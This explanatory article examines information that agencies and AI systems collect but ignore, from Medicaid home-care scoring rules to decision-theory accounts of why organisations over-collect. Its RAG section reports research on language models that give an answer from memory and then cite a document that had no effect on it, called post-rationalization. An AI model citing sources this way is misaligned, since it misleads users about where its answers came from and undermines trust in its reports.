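# Information that is collected but ignored, and the false legitimacy it gives decisions

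## What it means for a decision to ignore information it collected

Governments, companies and computer programs often gather more information for a decision than the decision depends on. An agency may ask an applicant hundreds of questions and score only a few dozen. An AI system may fetch documents and then give the same answer it would have given without them. The unused information can be harmless, but it matters when people trust a decision more because of information that had no effect on it. Trust or authority gained in this way is *false legitimacy*.

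Missouri assesses people who apply for home care under Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, with the interRAI Home Care assessment, a questionnaire of more than 250 questions. The state's new scoring rule counts the answers to only 57 of them, and applicants need 18 points to qualify. *Calculated Need* (Osman, Paul and Weil, 2025) describes a person who had received this care for years, had survived a stroke and was living with heart failure and severe pain. Under the new rule, that person scored 9 and lost eligibility.

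In an AI example from *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026), a language model given five retrieved passages correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the encyclopedia article on Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman television episode, which had mentioned neither Ledger nor the film, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the television episode instead.

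### Four situations that look alike from outside

A refusal letter or a finished answer rarely shows what happened to a particular piece of information. There are four possibilities, and three of them count as ignoring it.

A decision rule may have no place for some of the information collected. Missouri's formula has no term for roughly 200 of the answers, so the total is the same however the applicant answers those questions. Anyone who has the rule can confirm this by reading it. AI systems can exclude information in a similar way. The search system in *CITECHOICE* (Selvam and Ghosh, 2026) included at most 10,000 characters of page text per search result in the model's input, so the rest of a long page could not affect the output.

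A model may also receive a whole document as input and still give the answer it would have given without it. Reading the model's design cannot show whether this has happened, because nothing in the design prevents the document from influencing the answer. To find out, someone has to change the document and see whether the answer changes.

A decision can also ignore information because the person who should read it never opens it. Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the newsroom ProPublica in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims on medical grounds without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," one former company doctor said. According to company documents the reporters drew on, the doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna called the article "misleading and inflammatory"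 and argued that the lawsuits that followed misunderstand how the process works, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*. Hilton (2025) reported in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* that a judge granted the company partial summary judgment in spring 2025 and gave the plaintiffs a limited chance to amend their complaint. The allegation was therefore still unproved in court at that point.

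Even if ProPublica's account is entirely right, Cigna did not ignore all the information it had. The name of its system, PxDx, is short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", and Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports the conclusion that doctors were confirming an algorithm's decisions in bulk. On that reading, the algorithm used some data about each claim, but the patient file had no effect. Whether information was ignored is therefore a separate question for each item.

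In the remaining situation, someone weighs the information but other considerations outweigh it. Suppose a benefits officer reads a doctor's letter supporting an application, but refuses the application because the letter is two years old and a recent examination contradicts it. The officer did not ignore the letter, because a more recent letter or a less clear examination would have led to a different result. But the applicant sees only that they sent a letter and were refused, just as they would if nobody had opened it.

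### Sensitivity to an input

A letter that was read but outweighed could have changed the decision if its contents had been different, whereas an unopened letter could not. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) defines an input as having influence if, for at least one setting of all the other inputs, changing its value can change the output. Information that passes this yes-or-no test counts as *used* here, even if it made no difference in a particular case.

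How much an input matters is a question of degree. *Sensitivity to an input* is the probability that the decision changes when one replaces that input alone with the value from another, randomly chosen case. The definition comes from Datta, Sen and Zick (2016), in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*. For a decision rule c, a case x and an input i, with uᵢ standing for the borrowed value:

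sensitivity = Pr[ c(x with uᵢ in place of xᵢ) ≠ c(x) ]

This is the figure for one person. Averaging it over everyone gives the figure for the rule.

For example, a questionnaire might have 20 questions, of which five are scored. Each of the five gets 0 to 4 points, and applicants with a total of 12 or more get help. The other 15 answers are kept on file. Two applicants who differ only on those 15 always get the same result, so the decision has zero sensitivity to them, whether one answer changes or all 15 do.

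An applicant with 6 points, from scores of 2, 2, 2, 0 and 0, would still be refused if one of the zeros became a 4, because the total would be only 10. The decision still uses that question, because an applicant with 9 points who gains the same 4 points on it reaches 13 and gets help. If every score from 0 to 4 is equally common and the answers are independent of one another, a single scored question can change the result only when the other four add up to between 8 and 11. That happens in about 46 percent of cases, and the question's sensitivity is about 18 percent.

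But for the applicant with 6 points, sensitivity to each of the 20 questions, scored or not, is zero, because no single answer can add more than 4 points. Replacing both zeros together gets the applicant help in 6 of the 25 possible combinations. This pattern is common in real data. Datta and colleagues trained a classifier to predict from personal attributes whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they examined, no single input had any influence on the result. So an auditor who changes one input at a time and finds no effect has not shown that the person's information went unused. The auditor also has to change groups of inputs and look at other people.

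An answer can count in general but change nothing in a particular case. Under Missouri's rule, only the highest score within a category counts. In an example from the Missouri Department of Health and Senior Services' *Level of Care (LOC) Algorithm*, a participant with 6 points for delusions therefore gains nothing from the 3 points for wandering. *Is This Evidence Decision-Critical?* (2026) describes such a change as "absorbed" before it affects the decision.

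Correlation with the decisions is an unreliable test of whether a program uses a piece of information. Datta and colleagues imagine a moving company whose hiring program receives each applicant's gender and ability to lift heavy weights. The program may hire far fewer women than men, but if an analyst replaces every woman's gender entry with a random one and the number of women hired stays the same, the program is using lifting ability, which correlates with gender, rather than gender itself. The weights in a formula are also an unreliable measure of importance. Princeton CITP's *Revealing algorithmic rankers* (2016) works through a ranking of university departments in which size has the smallest weight, 0.2, but still determines which departments rank highest, because size varies most across departments and also correlates with another item in the score.

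Sensitivity is limited because it counts changed decisions without measuring how much each change matters. An answer on a form that changes one decision in a hundred can still be the most important answer for the person it concerns. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) treats a related measure, the probability that learning an uncertain quantity would change the best choice, as an alternative to measuring the value of that knowledge.

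### Language models, retrieved documents and citations

A *language model* is a program that learns patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to produce new text, fragment by fragment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that during training, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model whenever the model makes mistakes. These strengths are called weights, or parameters. The model's *parametric knowledge* is whatever it can state after training without any document. For most models, this includes the capital of Germany.

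Parametric knowledge has gaps and goes out of date, and models fill the gaps by making up plausible information. The usual remedy is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). A search component fetches documents for the question, software adds their text to the model's input, and the model uses it to write an answer, often with a citation to a document after each sentence. An *agent* is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine or a database, choose its next step based on the results, and take actions. The agent in Selvam and Ghosh's study, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, ran its own web searches for 129 everyday questions. It found a median of 12 documents per question and cited a median of six.

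Readers tend to assume that a sentence came from the source it cites. Khan and Bhuyan call a citation "a promise about provenance". Most evaluations check only *citation support*, meaning that the cited document backs the sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter standard, *citation faithfulness*, which requires that the system retrieved the document and that the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

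In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model answers a question about Germany's capital with "Berlin" and cites a document containing the sentence "The capital of Germany is Berlin". If the model drew the answer from that document, the citation is faithful. If it answered from parametric knowledge and then attached a document that seemed to fit, the document supports the answer but the citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalization*. The two answers are identical, so a reader cannot tell them apart by checking the source.

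Wallat and colleagues reason that if someone alters the relevant content of a faithfully cited document, either the statement citing it should change or the model should reach the same statement another way, such as from memory. The second possibility makes it hard to test from outside whether the model used the document. If a tester deletes the document and the model still answers "Berlin", the document may never have mattered, or the model may have relied on it and then answered from memory once it was gone. Inserting a passage that names a different city is more informative, because an answer that follows the passage proves that the document can affect the answer.

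Randomness also makes it harder to tell whether an input affected a decision, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers from unchanged inputs, whether a given page was cited changed in 15 percent of cases. Someone who edits a document and sees 15 percent of citation outcomes change may have measured only this randomness, and needs the rate for unedited reruns to compare with. Randomness can also hide an influence. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* gives the example of an output that combines a yes-or-no input with a coin flip. Changing the input reverses every result, but the overall split stays half and half.

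### When leaving information out does no harm

Leaving collected information unused is not a fault in itself, since the information is often redundant. Selvam and Ghosh had a separate model check 1,465 of the retrieved documents against the facts each answer needed, and 76 percent contained a verifiable quotation supporting at least one of those facts. They also counted at least 1,894 pairs of documents that came from the same search and supported the same fact. An agent that uses only one document from such a pair loses at most a second confirmation.

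Other material is irrelevant, and a decision should ignore it. Searches return off-topic passages, for example, and Wallat and colleagues consider a citation faithful only if adding irrelevant documents doesn't change it when the answer stays the same. The moving company has a stronger reason to ignore gender.

Information can also be too unreliable to act on. Osman and colleagues note that people answering a care assessment may forget when they last fell, overestimate what they can do, or be too embarrassed to answer honestly. This is a good reason to discount an answer but a weaker excuse for never reading it, since judging an answer unreliable normally requires reading it, or at least knowing that answers to that question are generally unreliable.

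The last reason is that the information serves some other declared purpose. The interRAI Home Care questionnaire is used for more than determining eligibility. In Canada, CIHI's *interRAI HC Outcome Scales and Screening Algorithms Reference Guide* (2026) covers other measures for it, including a scale for vulnerable persons at risk. So the count of 57 questions out of more than 250 is, by itself, weak evidence against Missouri. It matters that the other purpose is declared, though, because an applicant who knows that most of the questions are for planning care has no reason to think that they all affect eligibility.

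None of these reasons applies to the troubling cases, in which someone collected information specifically for the decision, the information was relevant, reliable and not duplicated, and it made no difference.

### Two claims that need separate evidence

Someone who says a decision has false legitimacy is claiming both that the decision ignored certain information and that collecting the information made people trust the decision more. Either claim can be true without the other. A form may include dozens of questions whose answers don't affect the decision and that nobody finds impressive, and people may trust a long assessment in which every item affects the result.

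Researchers who show that a decision ignored information it collected tend to assume that collecting the information gave the decision false legitimacy. Osman and colleagues use documents to show that eligibility rules score only part of the questionnaire. They also report that agencies and vendors treat research on the questionnaire's validity as if it applied to the scoring rule, and that many people wrongly believe the assessment decides eligibility. These findings are good grounds for suspecting false legitimacy, but they don't measure anyone's trust. Wallat and colleagues write that unfaithful citations "foster misguided trust", but at the end of the same paper they leave the effect of citations on users' trust to further research.

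Testing the second claim requires comparing two groups of people. Both groups would see the same decision, based on the same information, but only one would learn that the decision-maker had also collected much more. If that group trusts the decision more, the difference in trust is the false legitimacy.

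## Theories of why organisations collect more than they use

Gathering information takes time and money, so an organisation that collects far more than its decisions depend on seems to be wasting both. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, has a precise standard for judging whether it is. Ronald Howard, a founder of decision analysis, set it out in *Information Value Theory* (1966). The value of a piece of information is how much it can be expected to improve a decision. If every possible result would lead to the same choice, the value is zero, however accurate the information is. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) restates the standard for organisations: "Information is valuable when it can alter a consequential choice."

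### The value of information

Suppose an official must approve or refuse a request for help. Approving gains 1 if the need is real and loses 1 if it isn't, and refusing gives 0. From the application alone, the official estimates a 0.8 probability that the need is real. Approving is then worth 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so the official would approve.

The official could first order a medical report, which is negative for 30 percent of people whose need is real and for 80 percent of the others. Out of 100 such applicants, 80 have a real need, and 24 of those get a negative report. Of the other 20, 16 do. The probability that an applicant with a negative report has a real need is therefore 24 in 40, or 0.6. Approving is still worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, which is better than refusing. A positive report strengthens the case for approval, so the official approves either way and the report is worth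 0.

A better report might be negative for only 10 percent of real needs and still for 80 percent of the others. Now 24 of the 100 applicants get a negative report, and only 8 of them have a real need. The probability falls to 0.33, approving would lose 0.33 on average, and the official refuses. Refusing these 24 people avoids 16 losses and gives up 8 gains, an improvement of 8 over 100 applicants. The report is worth 0.08 per applicant, and the official should order it only if it costs less than that. In general:

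value of information = (expected payoff when choosing after seeing the result) − (expected payoff when choosing without it)

For the better report, this is 0.68 − 0.60 = 0.08. The formula suits someone who cares only about the average outcome. For someone who also dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* gives two other measures, the expected gain in utility and the highest price they should pay for the information.

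The weaker report is informative but worth nothing here. If an official reads it carefully and believes it, they will lower their estimate of the probability of need from 0.8 to 0.6 and still make the same decision. So proof that someone read a document, or even changed their mind somewhat because of it, doesn't show that the document could have affected the decision.

The report's value also depends on the case. For an applicant who starts at 0.6, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.36 and leads to a refusal, so the same report is worth 0.14. An agency that orders it for everyone will have many files in which it could not have changed the decision and some in which it determined the decision. Two reports can also have value together when neither has any alone. If two of the weaker reports make errors independently, two negative results lower the first applicant's probability from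 0.8 to 0.36, and the pair is worth 0.056.

The calculation assumes that one person gathers the information, pays for it and makes the decision. It also assumes that this person wants only the best result from that decision and has nobody else to convince. Most explanations of over-collection drop one or more of these assumptions.

### Feldman and March on signals and symbols

The organisation theorists Martha Feldman and James March argued in *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981) that real organisations regularly depart from the standard. They gather information after making a decision, and only what supports it. They ignore relevant material, request more before they have used what they have, and look for facts that are irrelevant to the choice. "They ask for reports and do not read them," Feldman and March wrote, in a passage that the management blog Eight to Late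 quotes in *The unspoken life of information in organisations*.

Feldman and March suggested asking why reasonably successful organisations would behave this way, rather than concluding that they are "systematically stupid" (their phrase, quoted in Gibbons, 2019, *March-ing Towards Organizational Economics*). Part of the answer is that people can absorb only so much, and some of what they gather turns out to be irrelevant. *Unpriced Internal Externalities and Structural Inefficiency in Organizations* (2026) adds that information held somewhere in an organisation may be unavailable, hard to interpret or too expensive to use when a decision is made. But Feldman and March thought other causes mattered more.

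One theory is that organisations collect too much because the people who gather information are usually not the people who use it. Eight to Late argues that managers in sales or finance want relevant facts, while the IT department that supplies them cares about volume. The suppliers never find out which facts changed a decision, and the managers don't pay for the ones that changed nothing. *Improving the use of health data for health system strengthening* describes a similar problem in public health, where data collection is often not designed around what decision-makers need to know. If this is the main cause, organisations can fix it. *Decision-Analytic Approaches to Operational Decision Making* (2013) describes how planners at the computer company Sun used value-of-information estimates to show the people gathering data which uncertainties mattered to the business.

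Feldman and March also attributed over-collection to hindsight. Decision-makers know that many of their choices will look wrong later, when everyone can see which fact would have helped. They therefore prepare for many possible outcomes, and most of the information they collect concerns outcomes that never happen.

Organisations collect other information for monitoring. A company tracks sales against targets and asks employees to log their hours, and it acts on the figures only when something is wrong. Most entries lead to no action, but the company is still using them, because a bad enough figure would trigger a response. A smoke detector is in use in the same way even if it never goes off. Treating every record that led to no action as ignored therefore overstates how much information an organisation ignores.

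People also supply information to get their way. Gibbons traces this idea to Richard Cyert and March, who argued in 1963 that departments will slant what they pass on and that the recipients, knowing this, will make an "interpretive adjustment". This gives each side a reason to produce more material and the decision-maker a reason to believe less of it. Feldman and March described the result as "a contest in (mostly unreliable) information". The decision-maker can be right to ignore the material. If an interested party would produce a negative report whether or not the need was real, that report would leave the official's estimate in the example at 0.8.

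Their best-known explanation is that information is a symbol of competent choice. Modern organisations are supposed to decide rationally. Outsiders often can't tell whether a decision was good, but they can see whether the people who made it gathered information. Reports, consultations and data systems therefore reassure superiors and the public whether or not anyone uses them. Eight to Late adds that more information brings greater credibility if it is presented attractively.

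In this last explanation, false legitimacy is a reason organisations collect information. If the surplus arises only because the people who gather information fail to coordinate with those who use it, any trust it produces is a side effect, and it may produce none.

### Meyer and Rowan on procedures kept for legitimacy

Four years earlier, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) had made a broader argument in *Institutionalized Organizations*, covering whole procedures and departments. They observe that society has fixed ideas about what a proper organisation contains, such as a personnel department, safety rules and certified professionals. They call these ideas "myths", meaning that people accept them as the rational way to do things without checking whether they work. An organisation that adopts them gains legitimacy, money and a better chance of survival, even if they don't make it more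 efficient.

General rules fit particular cases badly. A government-prescribed curriculum, for example, may not suit a given class. If the school follows it strictly, the teaching suffers, but if the school openly drops the curriculum, it loses support. According to Meyer and Rowan, organisations usually solve this problem by *decoupling*, which means keeping the formal procedure while letting staff work in whatever way gets the job done. Managers and outside bodies avoid close inspection, which would expose the gap between procedure and practice, and assume that everyone is acting competently and in good faith.

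Meyer and Rowan's example of econometric analysis, the statistical modelling of economic data, comes closest to information that is collected but ignored. "Though no one may read, understand, or believe them," they write, such analyses make a company's plans look legitimate to investors, customers and its own staff. If a plan fails, the managers can point to the analysis as evidence that they decided prudently. Meyer and Rowan also say that applicants, employees and government agencies are more willing to trust an organisation that uses accepted hiring methods such as personality tests.

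They write that the confidence ceremony produces is "in no way fraudulent" and may be the best way to get people to work hard under rules that don't fit. A gap between the official procedure and the real one is therefore weak evidence that anybody meant to deceive. They take no position on whether decoupled organisations serve society better or worse.

The theory also implies that organisations will collect too little data about results, because such data can destroy the confidence that a procedure creates. Meyer and Rowan say that hospitals try to ignore information on cure rates and that schools play down measures of achievement. Organisations should therefore keep more records of how carefully they made decisions than of how those decisions turned out. The pattern should be strongest in schools, government offices and research units, whose output is hard to judge, and weaker where customers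 can inspect the product, such as a car.

Later writers extended the idea from procedures to appearances in general. Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, discuss the "façade", a symbolic front that reassures the people whose resources an organisation depends on.

### Rival explanations

An unread report in a file is compatible with all of these accounts, and also with some that need no symbolism.

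The closest rival theory is that decision-makers collect information to protect themselves from blame. This overlaps with the hindsight argument and with the example of managers who point to their econometrics after a failure. The information still has to impress somebody, but that person is a future judge, auditor or journalist, so the decision-maker doesn't need to publicise it beforehand. Where the law obliges an agency to consider what people submit, a full file may also help it in court.

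This insurance can backfire, because a file can contain warnings. In the worked example, the official approves everyone without a real need, even though the weaker report is negative for 80 percent of them. Those negative reports would stay on file, and the official would have to explain to an inquiry why they were ignored. Someone who collects mainly for protection should therefore prefer reports that are likely to be favourable, or order them after making the decision. That would explain the after-the-fact justifications that Feldman and March noticed, but not why anyone would gather information indiscriminately.

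Option value is a more innocent explanation. Information that can't change today's decision may change a later one. The report that was worth nothing for an applicant with a probability of 0.8 would be worth 0.14 if new facts lowered that probability to 0.6.

Organisations may also collect more than they use because collection is cheap. If an extra question costs an agency almost nothing, even a slight chance that the answer will matter is enough to justify asking it, and once the question is on the form, nobody has much reason to remove it. The time and effort applicants spend answering it don't appear in the agency's budget.

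*Ignorant Decision Making and Educated Inertia* offers a political explanation, based on a formal model of organisations whose members disagree about goals. Leaders who already have enough support for a change go ahead without studying it first. Leaders who lack support commission a study to win people over, and often fail. This separation of learning from change is more common in the model when the environment is volatile, when members dislike risk, and when studying the current policy reveals little about the alternatives. A study that fails to win support can look ignored when it was not, because a sufficiently convincing result could have given the leaders the majority they needed.

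The explanations make different predictions about when collection should increase, and different findings would count against them.

| Explanation | Collection should increase when | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol of competence | Outsiders can see how much an organisation gathers but can't judge its results | People gather just as much when nobody outside will know |
| Insurance against blame | An inquiry, audit or lawsuit becomes more likely | People gather just as much for decisions that nobody can review |
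| Option value | Similar decisions will come up again and circumstances may change | Nobody returns to the records, or nobody could find them |
| Cheap collection | The collector's own costs fall | Collection stays at the same level once the collector has to pay |
| Political conflict | Leaders lack the support to make a change | Organisations do most of their studies before changes that everyone already supports |

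Several of these causes can apply to one organisation, or even to one form. An agency may add a question because it is cheap, keep it because a lawyer advises caution, and later mention the form's length to show how thorough it is. The reason for collecting information also doesn't determine how people react to it, so a question an agency added out of habit can still make applicants trust the result.

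### What later studies found

*Formal analysis and strategic decision making* (Langley, 1991) examined how three organisations used formal analysis in strategic decisions. Langley found that analysis and politics were closely linked, although many people had taken heavy use of analysis as a sign that an organisation decided rationally instead of politically. She suggested that the more people need to deal with one another, the more analysis they may need. That fits the political explanation and Feldman and March's account of strategic information. It fits less well with the explanation that information is cheap to collect, which gives no reason for analysis to increase with the need for interaction. Three organisations are enough to show that the link exists, but too few to show much about how often it occurs.

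An experiment in *Choosing and Using Information in Evaluation Decisions* (2025) counts against the idea that people gather too much whenever information is cheap. Participants evaluated candidates, earned more for accurate evaluations and could buy more signals about each candidate for 5 cents each. They tended to stop buying too early. Given their own beliefs when they stopped, another signal would have been worth more than 50 cents in about half of cases, and more than $1 in a third, if used correctly.

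These participants gathered the information, paid for it and made the decision themselves, as the standard theory assumes. Their behaviour suggests that over-collection in organisations comes more from dividing these roles among different people, or from having an audience, than from a general human desire for data. It doesn't prove this, because in other laboratory studies people sought information that could not help them.

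In health care surveys, people who work with data often say that much of it goes unused. In *Why, what and how do European healthcare managers use performance data*, 103 of 125 respondents agreed at least moderately that their sector collects a large amount of data and uses little of it. At a related workshop, 100 of 102 people said that organisations should make better use of the data they already have. These figures measure opinion, and a manager may call data unused because it never reaches their desk or because they don't see the effect it had elsewhere.

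In *Perceptions about data-informed decisions*, a study of health services in parts of South Africa with high rates of HIV, participants agreed that people used data selectively, for monitoring, for political purposes, for publicity or to report to the next level up. Some managers called collecting it a waste of time. But one manager, who reported on about five platforms, also used some of the figures in budgeting, for example to decide whether to buy more or less milk. The same data satisfied superiors and informed a practical decision, so evidence of a symbolic use doesn't rule out a practical one.

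Collecting data may even get in the way of using it. *From data collection to action* surveyed environmental health practitioners in eleven South African municipalities, and 45.7 percent said they used data for planning and decisions only sometimes or less often. Those who felt a heavier burden from data collection tended to use the data less, though the correlation was weak (−0.20, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). Because the survey was done at one point in time, it can't show whether the burden reduced use or whether people who saw no use for data found it more of a burden to collect.

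None of these surveys separates the symbolic explanation from its rivals, because they didn't vary who could see the collecting or who paid for it. Meyer and Rowan had proposed a more direct test in 1977, which was to find out whether banks will lend more to a firm whose plans include econometric projections, and whether the effect is larger in societies where such projections are standard. To isolate false legitimacy, the experimenter would also have to make sure the projections had not changed the plans or given the bank new information about the firm's prospects, since either could give the bank a good reason to lend more.

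The theories explain why over-collection could persist in organisations that otherwise function well, but not how common it is. Feldman and March's examples show that people sometimes request reports and leave them unread, but include no count of the reports that people did read. To estimate a rate, a researcher would need a full list of what an organisation collected for a set of decisions, and a way to find out whether each item, alone or with others, could have changed the outcome. Both are hard to get when people decide by judgement, but much easier when an agency publishes its questionnaire and the rule that turns the answers into a decision.

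## What the documents of assessment systems show

When an agency decides by a written scoring rule, anyone with the rule can work out which answers can affect the result. Showing that a scored question matters in practice is harder, because the question may change very few decisions.

Medicaid home care in the United States is useful for comparison because many states ask applicants the same questions but score the answers differently. Osman and colleagues, working for the research and advocacy group Upturn, obtained the scoring rules of Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey and Washington, DC, through public records requests and from documents the agencies had released. They oppose such rules altogether and want universal home care. Their commentary reflects that position, but their counts of scored questions come from the agencies' documents.

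### One questionnaire, five scoring rules

Most of these programmes offer home care only to people who need the level of care that a nursing home or similar institution provides. Federal rules require a standardised, face-to-face assessment of that need but let each state define the level. As of 2024, more than 25 states used the interRAI Home Care questionnaire for the assessment.

The questionnaire has 20 sections, on subjects such as memory, mood, continence, diagnoses and the person's home. States rely most on the Functional Status section, which covers ten basic activities, including bathing, dressing and eating, and eight more complex ones, including shopping, housework and managing medications. The assessor rates each activity from 0 (fully independent) to 6 (fully dependent), based on the most help the person needed in the past three days.

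A state's scoring rule turns these ratings into a result. Mississippi, Missouri and Washington, DC, add up points, while Nebraska and New Jersey check whether the person fits one of several profiles. The last column of the table shows the result under each of the five rules for one set of answers, from the stroke survivor who lost care in Missouri.

| Jurisdiction | interRAI questions scored, out of more than 250 | Sections used, out of 20 | Needed to qualify | Result for the same person |
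|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi | 48, plus 23 of the state's own | 10, plus one of the state's own | 50 of 408.5 points | Eligible (87.5 points) |
| Missouri | 57 | 11 | 18 of 129 points | Ineligible (9 points) |
| Nebraska | 71 or 72 (Osman and colleagues give both) | 13 | One of four profiles | Eligible |
| New Jersey | 11, plus one of the state's own | 3 | One of three profiles | Ineligible |
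| Washington, DC | 31 | 5 | 9 of 31 points | Ineligible (7 points) |

Even Nebraska's rule leaves out more than 170 of the questions, and New Jersey's leaves out about 240. Some are administrative questions that nobody would expect a state to score. But none of the five jurisdictions scores the questions about housework or climbing stairs, which concern everyday needs.

New Jersey and Washington, DC, also do not use the sections on continence, diagnoses and health conditions. The person in the example was incontinent and had heart failure, diabetes and chronic lung disease, among other diagnoses. In both places, the result would have been the same if the assessor had recorded none of this.

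An agency can answer that such facts affect the score indirectly, because someone weakened by heart failure will need more help with bathing. Washington's Medicaid agency made a similar argument when legal advocates complained that its score left out dementia, replying that the score is based on behaviours and abilities, many of which correspond to the symptoms of dementia. That is a fair reason to leave out the diagnosis, which reveals less about a person's needs than their abilities do. But Washington also leaves out the questionnaire's whole section on cognition, and the argument is a poor reason for doing so, because assessors use that section to record problems with memory and everyday decisions.

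Washington's treatment of meals is harder to defend as a way to avoid duplication. Its previous form counted help with preparing meals under the question on eating. The interRAI questionnaire has a separate question for each, and the new rule counts only eating. When the agency reassessed 1,591 people between July 2018 and April 2019, 14 percent lost home care because they didn't meet the new standard. Osman and colleagues don't report how many of them would have kept it if meal preparation had still counted.

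A rule that scores more questions isn't necessarily more generous. New Jersey's rule scores the fewest questions, yet someone who needs limited assistance (a rating of 3) with three of the basic activities in it qualifies. In Washington, the same three ratings can be worth only 3 of the 9 points needed to qualify.

Counting scored questions can also overstate how much of the information a rule uses. For a basic activity, Washington gives one point for a rating of 1, 2 or 3. A person who can bathe alone once someone has set out the towels gets the same point as a person who needs physical help. The assessor has to work out which of the three ratings is right, even though the choice doesn't affect the points.

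### One applicant under Missouri's rule

The Missouri applicant needed limited assistance with personal hygiene and with dressing the lower body. They needed someone to set things up for bathing, dressing the upper body, walking and using the toilet, and they needed a lot of help with housework and shopping. These and the other answers produced 9 points.

Missouri's rule doesn't score the housework question, so the applicant's total would be 9 whether they did all the housework or none of it. The housework rating doesn't affect any other applicant's total in the state either.

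The rule does score bathing, but only for ratings of 3 or higher. If the applicant had needed supervision in the bath (2) instead of help with setting up (1), the total would still have been 9.

Missouri gives 18 points to anyone who is confined to bed or depends entirely on others to move around. If the assessor had recorded either condition, the applicant would have qualified with every other answer unchanged.

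Some answers count only in combination with another. Difficulty in making oneself understood earns points only if the person also has difficulty with everyday decisions. For someone who has no difficulty with decisions, changing the first answer alone has no effect, so an auditor who tests one answer at a time could miss the connection, though anyone can see it by reading the rule.

People can't tell from an eligibility rule alone how many people it will exclude. Missouri published the first draft of its rule in December 2018, and advocates and people receiving care struggled to judge its effects from its logic. Upturn and Legal Services of Eastern Missouri then ran the draft on a sample of real assessments and found that up to 66 percent of current recipients would lose eligibility. After revisions, the consultancy Mercer found that a later draft would exclude 19 percent. The state estimated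 8 to 9 percent for the final version, which took full effect in October 2024, but didn't audit it.

These figures come from different samples and methods, so the exact differences mean little. But they show that rules built on the same questionnaire can exclude most recipients or fewer than a tenth, so research on the questionnaire can't establish that a scoring rule is sound.

Missouri's treatment of stairs is the clearest case of the state ignoring a relevant answer. The same state regulations govern nursing homes and home care. The interRAI question on moving around explicitly excludes help with stairs, although the regulations and the nursing home assessment do not exclude it. The interRAI questionnaire asks about stairs separately, but the home care rule gives that answer no points. A person who needs help with stairs could therefore score higher when applying for a nursing home than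 for care in their own home.

### Do the unscored questions serve care planning?

The usual defence of a long questionnaire is that the unscored answers help staff plan care. Whether a client can clean the kitchen, for example, is plainly relevant to deciding what a home care worker will do each week.

This defence works well for approved applicants. A refused applicant gets no care plan from the programme, so their answer about housework affected neither the decision nor a plan. The agency may still use the answer in statistics, but few applicants would sit through a long interview for that reason alone.

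The defence also requires agencies to be clear about what each part of the process does. Osman and colleagues found that agencies' public materials mostly discuss the choice of questionnaire and how assessors administer it, and rarely how officials and consultants designed the scoring. In Nebraska, Mercer wrote that the purpose of a comprehensive, well-made questionnaire is to "replace subjectivity with objectivity". Nebraska bases its decision on fewer than a third of the questions, though the questionnaire may well be comprehensive.

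The research that agencies cite has the same limitation. Some studies test whether two assessors give the same person the same ratings, and others test whether the ratings agree with older scales. Osman and colleagues give the example of someone with intermittent pain that was mild during the three days the questionnaire covers. Two assessors could agree that this person needs no help, and both would be wrong. Even perfect ratings wouldn't show that 18 points is the right threshold.

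Some of the people involved were franker in private. According to meeting minutes that Osman and colleagues obtained, a consultant told Nebraska officials that the idea of eligibility "being clear cut is a myth". In Missouri, a state webinar encouraged assessors to get applicants to confirm that they had understood the questions, so that applicants couldn't deny it at an appeal hearing. That confirmation protects the agency from challenge, which is one reason organisations collect information they don't need for the decision itself.

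### Arkansas: an error between the rule and the software

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their judgement to decide how many hours of home care people on Medicaid received. That year, the state began using software to set the hours. Nurses still filled in a long questionnaire based on one from interRAI. The software used about 60 of the recorded symptoms, conditions and needs to sort people into groups, each with a fixed number of hours.

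*What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* (Colin Lecher, The Verge, 2018) reports that an algorithm cut the weekly help for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, from 56 hours to 32. In another case, an assessor recorded that an amputee had no foot problems because the person had no foot. The software used that answer as designed, so an answer can mislead as badly when it counts toward the score as when it is ignored.

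Lawsuits revealed software errors that nobody could have found by reading the rule, which counted both cerebral palsy and problems related to diabetes. The software had mishandled cerebral palsy, which produced wrong results for hundreds of people and mostly reduced their hours. The vendor had also installed a version that left out the problems related to diabetes. A published rule is therefore good evidence of what an agency meant to use, but someone has to run test cases through the software to confirm that it follows the rule.

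Legal Aid of Arkansas brought the cases. The federal case concerned whether the state's notices had explained the cuts properly. In state court, a judge temporarily stopped the state from using the system, and the Arkansas Supreme Court upheld that order in 2017. In May 2018 the judge struck the rule down because the state had not given the public proper notice before adopting it. The judge did not decide whether 60 factors were enough to set someone's hours.

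In 2019, Arkansas switched to a different assessment and a method called the Task and Hour Standards, which calculates a person's hours by adding up standard times for tasks such as bathing and dressing. With a method like this, a recipient can see how many minutes each task accounts for and dispute that part of the calculation.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

There is a similar dispute at the national level in Australia. Since 1 November 2025, software has set older people's level of funding under Support at Home, the government's home care programme. An assessor interviews the person and enters the findings in the Integrated Assessment Tool. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) explains that one algorithm then assigns a funding classification and another decides how urgently the person should receive care. Assessors have no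 legal power to override either result.

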